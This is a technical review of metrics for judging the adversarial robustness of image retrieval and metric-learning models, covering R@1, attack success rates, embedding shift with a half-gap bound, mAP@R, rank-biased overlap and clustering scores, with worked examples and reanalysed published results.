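The clean and attacked figures should also cover the same queries. Kira and colleagues compute clean R@1 on every query but attack at most 1,000 per benchmark, because attacks are slow. For a benchmark with 27,592 queries, the relative drop between the two figures is only an estimate. They attacked all 607 queries of their smallest benchmark, where R@1 for one defended model fell from 68.9% to 45.1% at 2/255, a relative drop of 34.5%. On the larger benchmarks, also reporting clean R@1 for the attacked subset would allow a comparison on the same queries and take almost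 no extra work.

### Why QAIR's success rate differs from the drop in R@1

Li and colleagues report both measures for eight models on CUB, using 100 randomly chosen queries. The models date from 2021 or earlier, and the figures are useful here only for comparing the measures. All values are percentages.

| Network | Training loss | Clean R@1 | Attacked R@1 | Relative drop | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
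| BN-Inception | Multi-similarity | 61 | 16 | 74 | 69 |
| BN-Inception | Contrastive | 57 | 16 | 72 | 68 |
| BN-Inception | Hard mining | 62 | 24 | 61 | 64 |
| BN-Inception | Lifted structure | 62 | 14 | 77 | 71 |
| DenseNet121 | Multi-similarity | 66 | 8 | 88 | 72 |
| DenseNet121 | Contrastive | 66 | 10 | 85 | 70 |
| DenseNet121 | Hard mining | 66 | 12 | 82 | 27 |
| DenseNet121 | Lifted structure | 66 | 7 | 89 | 68 |

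For seven of the models, the success rate stays between 64% and 72% while the relative drop ranges from 61% to 89%. The remaining model, DenseNet121 with hard mining, has a success rate of only 27% and a relative drop of 82%.

An attack succeeds here only if none of the original 16 images appears among the new 16. This can be harder than lowering R@1, because an attack that puts a wrong bird first still fails if one original image remains in sixteenth place. For the DenseNet121 model with hard mining, correct first results fell from 66 to 12, so at least 54 queries went from right to wrong. Only 27 attacks replaced the whole list, so at least 27 of the newly wrong queries count as failed attacks.

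This goal can also be easier to reach than lowering R@1. A bird query has 58 positives on average, but the original list holds only 16 images. An attack can therefore replace all 16 and still leave a correct bird in first place. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They lengthened the list to 100 when they attacked Bing's visual search, whose gallery may hold thousands of similar images.

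The success rate and the relative drop in R@1 also have different denominators. The success rate covers all 100 queries, including those whose first result was wrong before the attack. The BN-Inception model with hard mining had 38 such queries. Replacing their result lists could raise the success rate but could not lower R@1, which may be why this model is the only one in the table whose success rate exceeds its relative drop.

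Li and colleagues defend their measure with a plot in which the success rate rises in proportion to the drop in recall. This is reasonable as a rough trend, and the measure needs no labels, but the DenseNet121 results show that it can't replace R@1 for comparing models. The two measures agree better on SOP, where the same network and training loss gave a success rate of 97% and a relative drop of 93%. A product query has only about four positives, so most of the 16 results are wrong before the attack and probably easier to displace.

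### When many images are equally correct

The disagreement is largest for the ACT-trained MNIST model of Zhou and colleagues. GTT left the original first image in the top four in only 1.1% of cases, yet R@1 under LTM was 96.6%.

Displacing one image is far easier than making R@1 fail in a gallery with so many near-identical digits. Suppose a handwritten 7 has its five nearest neighbours, all sevens, at distances of 0.100, 0.101, 0.102, 0.103 and 0.104, and its nearest negative at 0.900. An attack can push the first image out of the top four by changing distances by a few thousandths, but it has to close a gap of 0.800 to make R@1 fail.

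The two figures come from different attacks, so they were measured on different altered images. R@1 after GTT could be lower than 96.6%. It is probably still high, since ES, LTM and GTM all left R@1 at 93.2% or more, and most of GTT's successes probably replaced one image of the correct digit with another. Computing R@1 on the images GTT produced would give the actual value.

On SOP, where positives are scarce, the ACT-trained model kept the original image in the top four in 15.3% of cases, and its R@1 under LTM was 21.6%. It looks more robust than the MNIST model by GTT but far less robust by R@1, though the budgets also differ (8/255 for SOP and 77/255 for MNIST). GTT doesn't distinguish between the undefended and EST models on MNIST, which both scored 0.0%, although the EST model kept a much higher R@1 under LTM.

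## How far does an attack move an embedding, and when does that distance matter?

Success rates barely distinguish models when almost every attack fails or almost every attack succeeds. Embedding shift varies continuously, so it can still separate those models, but it is hard to interpret on its own. A query's first result is certain to stay correct if the shift is less than half of the query's gap, which is how much farther the nearest incorrect image is from the query than the nearest correct one. A shift that is harmless in one model can therefore cause retrieval errors in another whose embeddings lie closer together.

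### Measuring the shift

For a query q and its attacked version q̃, the embedding shift is

s = d(q̃, q) = ‖f(q̃) − f(q)‖,

and the average embedding shift is the mean of s over all attacked queries. Like any distance between embeddings of length one, it runs from 0 to 2. A shift of about 1.41 puts the new embedding at a right angle to the old one.

On the undefended models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2021, the ES attack moved embeddings by an average that ranged from 1.31 on MNIST to 1.82 on CARS. A shift of 1.82 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about −0.65 between an image and its attacked copy. R@1 under the same attack was close to zero on both benchmarks, so the extra distance on CARS hardly mattered.

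ES needs neither labels nor a gallery, so an evaluator can measure the shift before knowing which collection the model will search. A stronger attack could give a worse value, as it could for attacked R@1.

### The half-gap condition

Let p be the query's nearest positive and n any negative. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, so

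d(q̃, p) ≤ d(q, p) + s,

d(q̃, n) ≥ d(q, n) − s.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

d(q̃, n) − d(q̃, p) ≥ d(q, n) − d(q, p) − 2s ≥ gap − 2s.

If s is less than half the gap, the right-hand side is positive, so every negative is still farther away than p. A positive therefore ranks first, though it may be a different one than before.

The lamp photograph's nearest positive is 0.50 away and its nearest negative is 0.80 away, so the threshold is half the difference, 0.15. After a shift of 0.10, the positive is at most 0.60 away and the negative at least 0.70, so the positive still ranks first. The same reasoning applies to R@10 if the tenth-nearest negative replaces the nearest one.

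The smallest shift that can change the first result depends on which images the attacker can alter. Changing a single gallery image alters only one of the two distances, so the first result stays correct as long as the shift is below the full gap. Tian and colleagues calculate that an attack on the query, the positive and the negative together can succeed by shifting each embedding by as little as a quarter of the gap. They were designing attacks for training, but the calculation also applies to an adversary who controls all three images.

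The condition doesn't hold for cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. As Croce and colleagues point out, cosine distance satisfies the triangle inequality only after taking its square root. In cosine distance, the lamp photograph lies 0.125 from the positive and 0.320 from the negative, which would put the threshold at about 0.098. But if the positive and the negative lie on opposite sides of the photograph, a shift of only 0.013 can be enough to swap their ranking. An evaluator who stores cosine similarities should convert them to Euclidean distances before applying the condition.

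### Why a large shift can be harmless

The half-gap condition is sufficient but not necessary. If an attack moved the lamp photograph's embedding onto its nearest positive, the shift would be 0.50, more than three times the threshold, but the search would work better than before.

How much damage a shift can do depends on where the positive and the negative lie as seen from the query. If θ is the angle between the two directions, Tian and colleagues approximate the largest change in the gap as

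2 sin(θ/2) × shift.

When the positive and negative images lie in opposite directions, moving towards the negative also moves the embedding away from the positive, so the gap closes at twice the rate of the shift. When they are 60 degrees apart, the gap closes at the same rate as the shift. When they lie in almost the same direction, it hardly closes at all.

There is also an exact threshold for any one pair. The points equally far from p and n form a flat boundary halfway between them, and the query must cross it before n can overtake p. Its distance from that boundary is

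(d(q, n)² − d(q, p)²) / (2 d(p, n)).

For the lamp photograph, the numerator of this fraction is 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. The positive and the negative can be at most 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30 apart, which gives 0.15, the half-gap again. The query has to move at least 0.24 if they are 0.80 apart and at least 0.39 if they are 0.50 apart. An evaluator who has the gallery can calculate this value for every negative and use the smallest as a sharper threshold. The smallest value may not come from the nearest negative, because a more distant one may lie in a direction that requires the query to move less.

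Zhou and colleagues designed the EST defence because they reasoned that every attack must move an embedding noticeably and in the right direction, so reducing the shift should weaken all attacks. This reasoning can fail badly, as it did for two of their own MNIST models. Both were trained with one attack step instead of many, which takes less computation.

| Model | Average shift | R@1 under ES | R@1 under LTM | R@1 under GTM |
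|---|---|---|---|---|
| EST, one-step training | 0.633 | 63.2 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| ACT, one-step training | 1.241 | 10.0 | 66.4 | 25.9 |

The ACT model's embeddings moved twice as far as the EST model's, and its R@1 under ES was much lower, as expected from the larger shift. But under LTM and GTM, which aim at wrong answers, it kept about three times the EST model's R@1. The largest possible shift therefore predicted R@1 well under ES, the attack that maximises it, but poorly under LTM and GTM.

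### Collapse and shrinkage

Suppose every distance between a model's embeddings shrinks to a tenth of what it was. Each ranked list stays the same because the order of the distances hasn't changed. The gaps and the shifts that an attack can cause are both ten times smaller, so exactly the same attacks succeed, even though the average shift might fall from 0.30 to 0.03. Embeddings of length one can't shrink exactly like this because they have to stay on the unit sphere, but they can crowd into a small patch of it with much the same effect.

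Collapse is the extreme case. Tian and colleagues identify two signs of it, entangled classes and small distances between embeddings. They measure entanglement by separability, which is close to zero in a collapsed model. Separability is the average distance to negatives minus the average distance to positives, all divided by the average distance between images. Shrinkage without entanglement is milder, because the distances are small but still mostly in the right order.

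Collapse can give a model a perfect shift score even though it retrieves no better than chance. Zhou and Patel trained a CUB model with an attack that pushed each triplet until the anchor was as far from the positive as from the negative. This proved too hard, and the model collapsed. Its average shift was 0.000, but its clean R@1 was 0.8%, while picking a gallery image at random would be right about 1% of the time. An EST model with a different way of choosing triplets collapsed partially, with an average shift of 0.013 and a clean R@1 of 6.3% in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

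Both of these models can be spotted by their low clean R@1. Shrinkage is harder to spot because it can leave clean R@1 almost unchanged. Zhou and Patel added a term to their training loss that keeps a clean anchor closer to its attacked version than to another image of the same class. The table shows three CUB models that differ only in the weight of this term.

| Weight | Clean R@1 | Average shift | R@1 under ES | Similarity to target under TMA |
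|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0 | 0.783 | 16.8 | 0.567 |
| 0.5 | 37.2 | 0.487 | 17.1 | 0.806 |
| 1.0 | 36.0 | 0.329 | 17.0 | 0.907 |

The shift more than halved, while R@1 under the attack that produced it stayed at about 17%. The last column, where the apparent success of TMA grows as the shift falls, suggests why. If embeddings move less and still end up closer to a random target, they must have started closer to it.

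These figures also give a rough limit on how spread out each space was. Before the attack, the distance between the query and its target was at most the shift plus the distance that corresponds to the similarity under TMA. For the three models, this limit averages about 1.71, 1.11 and 0.76. The measured shift is 46%, 44% and 43% of it, so the whole space probably contracted by about the same proportion as the shift.

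### A tiny shift on Fashion-MNIST

The SES defence of Zhou and colleagues adds the largest shift of each image in the triplet to the triplet loss, so training can lower the total loss by contracting the embedding space without making any query harder to attack. With a margin of 0.2, a fully collapsed model has a total loss of 0.2, all of it from the triplet loss, because its embeddings cannot shift. A model that separates every triplet perfectly but allows each image to shift by 0.1 has a total loss of 0.3.

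The table compares SES with the other Fashion-MNIST models at a budget of 77/255. "Share kept" is R@1 under ES divided by clean R@1.

| Defence | Average shift | Clean R@1 | R@1 under ES | Share kept | R@1 under GTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.531 | 87.6 | 0.1 | 0% | 6.7 |
| EST | 0.381 | 78.6 | 57.2 | 73% | 17.6 |
| SES | 0.022 | 71.2 | 51.4 | 72% | 51.2 |
| ACT | 0.450 | 79.4 | 58.5 | 74% | 68.0 |

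The shift for ACT was about 20 times that for SES, but ES did almost the same relative damage to both. Under GTM, the model with the larger shift did better.

With SES, the average similarity to a random target under TMA was 0.964, or a distance of about 0.27. The shift was 0.022, so random pairs of images were already within about 0.29 of each other, on average, before any attack. With ACT, the similarity was only 0.216, and random pairs must have been at least 0.78 apart on average before the attack. Zhou and colleagues suspect that shrinkage explains the small shift with SES.

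Such a small shift did so much harm because many queries had very small gaps. The half-gap condition implies that a query can go from right to wrong only if its gap is at most twice its shift. With SES, at least 28% of the initially correct queries went wrong, so any of them with the average shift must have had a gap of about 0.044 or less.

A defence can limit the shift without rewarding the network for crowding its embeddings together. FARE, which was used to train some of the robust CLIP and DINO models that Croce and colleagues tested in 2025, starts from a pretrained network and keeps a frozen copy of it. It penalises the squared distance between the attacked image's embedding in the new network and the clean image's embedding in the frozen copy. If the new embeddings crowded together, they would move away from these fixed reference points and the penalty would rise. Keeping both the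 clean and the attacked embedding within some distance of the same reference point also keeps them within twice that distance of each other. On the content-filter task, the resulting CLIP model recognised 92.2% of unmodified unsafe images, compared with 91.6% for the original, so it had not collapsed.

### Comparing the shift with the distance between classes

Within a single benchmark, the raw shift sometimes ranks defences correctly. In the tables of Tian and colleagues, the average shift on CUB is 0.82 for ACT, 0.50 for HM and 0.16 for CA-TRIDE, and the share of R@1 kept under ES is 40%, 51% and 62%, respectively. But the shift is about five times smaller for CA-TRIDE than for ACT, while the share of R@1 kept is only about 1.5 times larger. At least part of the drop in shift occurs because CA-TRIDE places all embeddings closer together. Images of different classes are 0.287 apart on average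 in the CA-TRIDE model, while the TMA result for ACT implies that random pairs in the ACT model are at least 0.53 apart.

Shrinkage also explains why CA-TRIDE reaches a similarity of 0.97 under TMA on CUB, which looks much worse than the 0.47 for ACT. At a distance of 0.287, two images already have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, so the attack raised the similarity by only about 0.01. Tian and colleagues instead argue that a cosine-based attack is unsuitable for models trained with Euclidean distance, but both measures rank embeddings of length one in the same order.

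Dividing the shift by a measure of how far apart the classes are gives a fairer comparison. Tian and colleagues don't publish this ratio for their finished models, but they do report the average distance between images of different classes and the average distance between images of the same class. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a rough estimate of how far apart the classes are.

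| CA-TRIDE model | CUB | CARS | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Mean distance between classes | 0.287 | 0.325 | 0.664 |
| Mean distance within classes | 0.226 | 0.256 | 0.438 |
| Difference | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.226 |
| Shift ÷ difference (calculated from the published figures) | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Share of R@1 kept under ES | 62% | 64% | 89% |

The raw shifts are nearly equal, and CARS has the smallest, although the SOP model keeps far more of its R@1. The ratio ranks the three models correctly and clearly separates SOP from the other two.

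This is weak evidence, since three points would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Dividing by only the distance between classes gives the same order, with ratios of 0.56, 0.40 and 0.21, so we can't tell from these data which divisor is better. The benchmarks also differ in how many positives each query has, which independently affects R@1.

The averages are also an imperfect guide to R@1, which depends on the nearest positive and the nearest negative. A bird query has dozens of positives, and the nearest may be much closer than the mean within-class distance. This may be partly why the CUB model keeps 62% of its R@1 even though the average shift is 2.6 times the difference between the class distances.

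### Scaling the shift for each query

The half-gap condition applies to individual queries, so the most useful ratio does too:

scaled shift = s / (gap / 2).

If the value is below 1, the first result is certain to stay correct under that attack, but above 1 it might not. Queries whose first result was already wrong have a negative gap or none, and the evaluator should count them separately.

The average alone can hide queries that may fail. Suppose an attack moves each of 100 queries by 0.10, and half of the queries have a half-gap of 0.28 while the other half have 0.02. The first 50 have a scaled shift of 0.36 and can't fail, but the other 50 have a scaled shift of 5 and may all fail. Dividing the average shift by the average half-gap of 0.15 gives 0.67, which wrongly suggests that all the queries are safe. An evaluator should therefore report the distribution of scaled shifts, for instance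 the median, the 90th percentile and the share of all queries below 1.

That share is also a lower bound on R@1 for the same attacked images. If 40% of queries are below 1 and attacked R@1 is 70%, then 30% of all queries succeeded only because their embeddings moved in a harmless direction. An attack such as GTM might make some of these queries fail without a larger shift. If the share is close to attacked R@1, few queries succeeded this way.

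Two other ways of scaling the shift are easier to calculate but less informative. To compare attacks during training, Tian and colleagues divide the shift by the average distance between images. This corrects for a uniform contraction of the space but doesn't show whether the classes are still separate. On Fashion-MNIST, the SES and ACT models kept almost the same share of their R@1 under ES, yet the shift would be at least 26% of the average distance for ACT and, if distances don't vary much, roughly 8% for SES.

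The other option is to divide the shift by the size of the pixel change that caused it. This estimates the network's local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change near a given image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, so a shift of 0.16 gives a ratio of about 5. The ratio helps compare studies that used different budgets, but it doesn't correct for shrinkage, because making the embeddings ten times smaller also makes the ratio ten times smaller.

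Dividing the half-gap by the Lipschitz constant would give a pixel budget below which the query is safe. With a half-gap of 0.15 and a constant of 5, the budget would be 0.03, just under 8/255. But an attack can only underestimate the constant, so the true safe budget may be smaller. The exceptions are networks such as LipSim, one of the models Croce and colleagues compare, whose design puts a proven upper limit on the constant.

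Any threshold is valid only for the gallery the gaps came from, so evaluators have to recalculate it whenever that gallery changes.

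## How do the retrieved neighbours change, and which metrics show it?

An embedding shift that changes the results may only swap two correct pictures, or it may remove every correct picture. Some metrics use labels to measure whether the results are still correct, while others compare the lists before and after the attack and need no labels. R@1 suits a system that acts on the first result, but it can stay at 100% while most of the list gets worse. Evaluators should therefore also report a metric that covers more of the list, using the same attacked images, and rely on list comparisons mainly when they have no labels.

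### One list before and after an attack

Suppose the shop's gallery has 1,000 images. Four of them, L1 to L4, show the lamp, and the rest are negatives, labelled N. An attack on the shopper's photograph changes the first ten results and moves L4 down to 20th place.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | L1 | L2 | L3 | N1 | N2 | L4 | N3 | N4 | N5 | N6 |
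| After | L3 | N7 | L1 | N1 | N8 | L2 | N9 | N2 | N10 | N11 |

The metrics disagree about how much harm this attack did.

| Metric | Labels needed? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| R@1 and R@10 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Average precision | Yes | 91.7% | 59.2% |
| Average precision at R | Yes | 75.0% | 41.7% |
| Neighbour overlap, first ten | No | 100% | 50% |
| Rank-biased overlap | No | 1.00 | 0.47 |
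| Rank percentile of L1 | No | 0% | 0.2% |

### Metrics that need labels

R@1 depends only on the first result, and R@10 depends only on whether the first ten include a positive. As long as a lamp picture stays in first place, an attack could put the other 999 images in any order without changing either score.

Average precision uses the places of all the positives, which were 1, 2, 3 and 6 before the attack and 1, 3, 6 and 20 after it:

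before: (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/6) / 4 = 91.7%,

after: (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 4/20) / 4 = 59.2%.

The mean over all queries is mAP. Musgrave and colleagues use mAP@R, which counts only the first R places, where R is the number of positives. With R = 4, it falls from (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 4 = 75.0% to (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 41.7%. L4's fall from sixth to 20th place does not affect mAP@R, because both places are outside the first four.

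Both versions depend on class size. Suppose 16 of the negatives ranked below 20th place were also pictures of the lamp. The shopper would see the same first 20 results, but R would be 20, and the attack would lower mAP@R from 18.3% to 11.8%. The same attack therefore lowers mAP@R by 33 points with four positives and by 6.5 points with 20. The relative drops are closer, at 44% and 35%.

### Metrics that compare two lists

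Neighbour overlap at K is the number of images common to both lists of K, divided by K. If two lists of ten share five images, the overlap is 50%. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of visibility in AI search, instead uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. In this example, that gives 5/15, or 33%. For lists of equal length, the two measures rank attacks in the same order, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the damage.

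Overlap counts every replacement equally. Four of the five images that left the list were negatives, and other negatives took their places, which hardly matters to the shopper. An attack that replaced ten correct birds with ten other correct birds would reduce the overlap to zero without making any result wrong. QAIR's success criterion has the same problem. Overlap can also stay high when an attack does real harm. If an attack reversed the order of the original ten results, the overlap would be 100%, but N6 would be first.

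Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account by comparing the lists at every depth. As Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, define it, the agreement A(d) is the overlap of the first d places, and

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ over d = 1, 2, 3, … of p^(d−1) × A(d).

*Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) interprets p as the probability that a user who has looked at one position in a ranking goes on to the next. At p = 0.9, the user looks at ten positions on average. In the lamp example, agreement is 0 at depths 1 and 2, 2/3 at depth 3, 3/4 at depth 4 and 1/2 at the final depth.

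RBO is defined as an infinite sum, and studies differ in how they apply it to finite lists. *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) stops at the last item. At p = 0.9, that gives the lamp example 0.29, but two identical ten-item lists would score only 0.65. According to Corsi and Urbano, most people report an estimate that also covers the unseen ranks. For lists of equal length, it assumes that agreement stays at its last value, which raises the example's score to 0.47. The choice of p matters even more, since p = 0.5 gives 0.17. An RBO score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing p and how the study treated the end of the list.

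RBO gives most weight to the first places, so swapping L1 for L3 lowers the score sharply, although the shopper still sees the right lamp first. Corsi and Urbano show that ordering tied items by their identifiers inflates RBO, because the tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. Ties can occur in image search when a gallery contains duplicate pictures.

The change in rank percentile measures how far one chosen image moves in the ranking. L1 moves from first to third of 1,000, or from 0% to 0.2%, and L4 moves from 0.5% to 1.9%. In a gallery of 60,000, L4's fall of 14 places would change its percentile by only 0.02 percentage points, but L4 would still drop off the first page.

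### R@1 and mAP@R under the same attack

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports both R@1 and mAP@R. Its networks are 50-layer ResNets from the early period of this research, so the results are useful here only for comparing the metrics. The attack is five-step PGD using each image's nearest positive, with a budget of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5/255). The table shows models trained with and without adversarial training, all using a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart.

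| Benchmark | Adversarial training | R@1, clean → attacked | Share kept | mAP@R, clean → attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | No | 59.1 → 3.9 | 7% | 21.0 → 3.4 | 16% |
| CUB | Yes | 58.2 → 20.3 | 35% | 20.2 → 8.8 | 44% |
| CARS | No | 74.0 → 1.4 | 2% | 20.9 → 1.9 | 9% |
| CARS | Yes | 72.1 → 35.7 | 50% | 19.5 → 9.7 | 50% |
| SOP | No | 71.8 → 0.7 | 1% | 44.7 → 1.5 | 3% |
| SOP | Yes | 66.7 → 53.6 | 80% | 39.0 → 30.4 | 78% |

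On clean images, mAP@R falls further below R@1 when classes are larger. Without adversarial training, mAP@R is 62% of R@1 on SOP, where a query has about four positives, but only 36% on CUB and 28% on CARS, where it has dozens. On CUB, R@1 requires only one bird of the right species, which is much easier than filling all 58 places that mAP@R scores.

Under attack, the adversarially trained CARS model looks far more robust than the CUB model by R@1 (35.7% against 20.3%), but only slightly more robust by mAP@R (9.7% against 8.8%). The gap between the models would therefore look much larger to someone building a system that shows one match than to someone building one that shows a page of results.

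On CARS and SOP, the attacked models without adversarial training score higher on mAP@R than on R@1. This is possible because a query with a wrong first result can still have positives farther down the list. The attack focuses on a single positive, which is probably why it often damages the first result more than the rest.

Panum and colleagues' formula for mAP@R adds up the precision at all R places, while Musgrave and colleagues' formula counts only the places holding a positive. The first formula would give the lamp example 94% before the attack and 67% after it. The difference is probably a misprint, since Panum and colleagues say they adopted the metric from Musgrave and colleagues, but anyone comparing mAP@R across papers should check which formula the code uses.

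### Two million distractors and a compressed index

The galleries in these benchmarks are small compared with a real image collection. *ARIA* (Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a much larger one, a trusted database of original images with two million stock photographs added as distractors. The task is to trace a picture found online back to its original, so that a reader can see whether someone has edited it. The attack runs 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 to move the query's embedding away from its original's, then saves the result as a JPEG, as a real attacker would have to.

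Comparing a query with every stored embedding is slow at this scale, so the main tests use an approximate index from the FAISS search library. The index divides the embeddings into 1,024 groups and normally searches only the groups nearest to the query. It also compresses each embedding into 16 short codes, which makes the distances inexact. An appendix reports the same test with exact search. The table gives both results for queries that are edited versions of the originals.

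| Model | Search | Clean R@1 | Attacked R@1 | Attacked R@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | Exact | 94.4 | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| No adversarial training | Compressed | 88.6 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| ARIA, trained at 4/255 | Exact | 96.1 | 93.4 | 97.3 |
| ARIA, trained at 4/255 | Compressed | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.9 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | Exact | 97.4 | 79.7 | 92.4 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | Compressed | 86.3 | 31.2 | 56.1 |

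Compressing the index for approximate search lowered the robust classifier's clean R@1 by 11 points and its attacked R@1 by 48, while the ARIA model lost 4.5 and 8.3 points. These attacked scores contradict the description by Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues of the loss from approximate search as uniform across methods. One likely reason for the difference is that the classifier's embeddings have 2,048 numbers and ARIA's have 256, so compressing both to 16 codes discards more of the classifier's. Attacked queries also tend to lie farther from their originals, which leaves less room for errors in the distances. An evaluator who tests with exact search can therefore greatly overestimate the robustness of a system that uses a compressed index.

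R@100 shows whether the correct image is still among the first 100 results after an attack. With the compressed index, the robust classifier ranked the correct image first for 31% of attacked queries and in the first 100 for 56%. For the 25% of queries where it ranked between 2nd and 100th, a slower second stage that re-examines 100 candidates could still find it. This second stage could do little for the model without adversarial training, because the correct image fell outside the first 100 in more than 95% of cases.

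A larger gallery gives more chances for a wrong match. Suppose that, after an attack, a random distractor has a probability g of lying closer to the query than the positive does. If the distractors are independent, the positive stays ahead of M of them with probability (1 − g)^M. With g at one in a million, that probability is 99.95% for 500 distractors and 13.5% for two million. In another ARIA result, the model trained at 8/255 kept an R@1 of 60.0% against attacks at 16/255, but the gallery had only 500 distractors, so the result is hard to extend to large collections.

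### When the system groups images instead of ranking them

Some systems use embeddings to sort unlabelled images into groups (clustering), such as all pictures of the same product. Ke (2025) argues in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* that clustering is harder to defend than search. In a search with a fixed gallery, the attacker can alter only the query image, whereas in clustering they may have altered both images being compared. If an attack can shift any embedding by 0.10, altering both images can change the distance between them by up to 0.20.

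The usual score is normalised mutual information, or NMI:

NMI = 2 × I(classes, clusters) / (H(classes) + H(clusters)).

H is entropy, the uncertainty about which class or cluster a random image belongs to. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class. Suppose N1 to N6 all show one rival lamp, and a system divides the ten images of the original list into two clusters. If the clusters match the product classes, NMI is 100%. If an attack on the images moves L2 and L4 into the rival's cluster, the clusters contain two and eight images. The entropies are then 0.673 for the classes and 0.500 for the clusters, the mutual information is 0.223, and NMI falls to 38%.

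Ke attacked MobileNetV2, a small network, with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The paper proposes a defence called Ensemble Adversarial Training (EAT), which trains several networks on different parts of the data, using images that attack all of them at once. In-Shop is a benchmark of clothing pictures.

| Benchmark | Defence | NMI, clean → attacked | F1, clean → attacked | R@1, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
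| CUB | None | 60.0 → 31.0 | 22.7 → 1.7 | 53.3 → 7.2 |
| CUB | EAT | 56.9 → 38.0 | 19.3 → 4.8 | 52.8 → 24.0 |
| In-Shop | None | 86.9 → 82.5 | 15.0 → 3.4 | 61.0 → 16.3 |
| In-Shop | EAT | 86.8 → 85.3 | 14.4 → 10.0 | 58.7 → 43.2 |

On In-Shop without a defence, NMI fell by only four points while R@1 lost almost three quarters of its value. The clustering did not really survive the attack. The test set has 14,218 images in 3,986 classes, or about 3.6 per class. Even if the groups were random, knowing an image's group would narrow its class from 3,986 possibilities to about four. With equal groups, as many as there are classes, random grouping would score about

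1 − ln 3.6 / ln 3,986 = 85%.

The attacked model's 82.5% is therefore no better than chance. This formula assumes that nearly all the images in a random group belong to different classes. On CUB, which has 3,089 images in only 100 classes, many random groups would contain several images of the same class. Allowing for this raises the chance score to about 30%, so the attacked score of 31.0% is also close to chance. F1, which combines the precision and recall of the grouping, shows the damage more clearly on both benchmarks. Adjusted mutual information would also avoid the problem because it subtracts the score expected by chance.

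### Ordinary changes to an image

Tests that alter images with rain, blur or poor lighting measure how well a system handles typical difficulties, whereas a white-box attack searches for the most harmful change within a set limit. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) applied about 50 kinds of change, each at a single strength, to three image collections. They tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon.

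For each kind of change, the gallery holds every original image and one altered copy of each. A search returns as many images as the query's category contains, and every image from another category counts as a failure. The table shows some results for OpenCLIP. PCA jitter, a slight change of colour, barely moves the embeddings and can serve as a control.

| Change | Cosine similarity to the original, ImageNet | Failures per 600 results, ImageNet | Failures per 2,000 results, CIFAR-10 |
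|---|---|---|---|
| PCA jitter | 0.999 | 265 | 572 |
| Simulated weather | 0.738 | 315 | 1,131 |
| Shuffled patches | 0.279 | 400 | 936 |
| IP-Mix (blends several images) | 0.474 | 128 | 291 |
| PGD | 0.943 | 266 | 782 |

Simulated weather nearly doubled the failures on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, but raised them by less than a fifth on the sharper ImageNet photographs. De Silva and colleagues rank simulated weather among the most useful tests because the pictures still look fairly realistic, unlike those with shuffled patches. They also warn that weather lowered the cosine similarity to 0.288 on CIFAR-10, where the content may be so obscured that a different result is the right response.

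PGD seems almost harmless on ImageNet, with only one more failure than the control despite a large budget of 20 brightness levels. This is consistent with the near-total failures that other studies report, because R@1 fails when a single wrong image ranks first, which can add as little as one failure to a list of 600. The paper describes the queries as original photographs in its account of the experiment but as altered ones in its formal definition. If they were originals, the attack changed only gallery images.

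In the study, the distance between an image's original and altered embeddings had almost no correlation with failures across the different changes (−0.03). Failures correlated much better (0.67) with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an embedding is and gives more weight to directions in which embeddings normally vary little. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size, which fits the geometry of the half-gap condition.

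However, the strongest examples of large embedding shifts with few failures, IP-Mix and four similar techniques, are doubtful. On the third collection, from the video-surveillance company March Networks, the five techniques' OpenCLIP failure counts are almost exactly half the control's, and IP-Mix's count is also close to half on the other two collections. Searches that returned half as many images would produce this pattern. If that happened, the failure counts for these techniques are artificially low, and the true correlation between distance and failure is probably higher than −0.03.

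The comparison with unaltered collections has a similar problem. PCA jitter, a barely visible colour change, should leave the odds of failure unchanged, and on the March Networks images it did, with an odds ratio of 1.00. On ImageNet the ratio was about 0.15, which would mean that the jitter prevented most failures. De Silva and colleagues attribute low ratios to the doubled number of results, but the number also doubled in the March Networks searches. Comparisons with PCA jitter on the same collection are safer than comparisons with the study's unaltered baseline.

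## What does a single accuracy number hide?

Attacked R@1 records only whether the first result is correct. Two models with the same score can differ in how close their queries came to failing and in how well they withstand a different attack. Embedding shift and list comparisons show some of these differences, but both can rank models differently from attacked R@1. For a system that uses only the first result, attacked R@1 is still the best single number, provided it is measured under the most damaging of several attacks.

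### Three models on a circle

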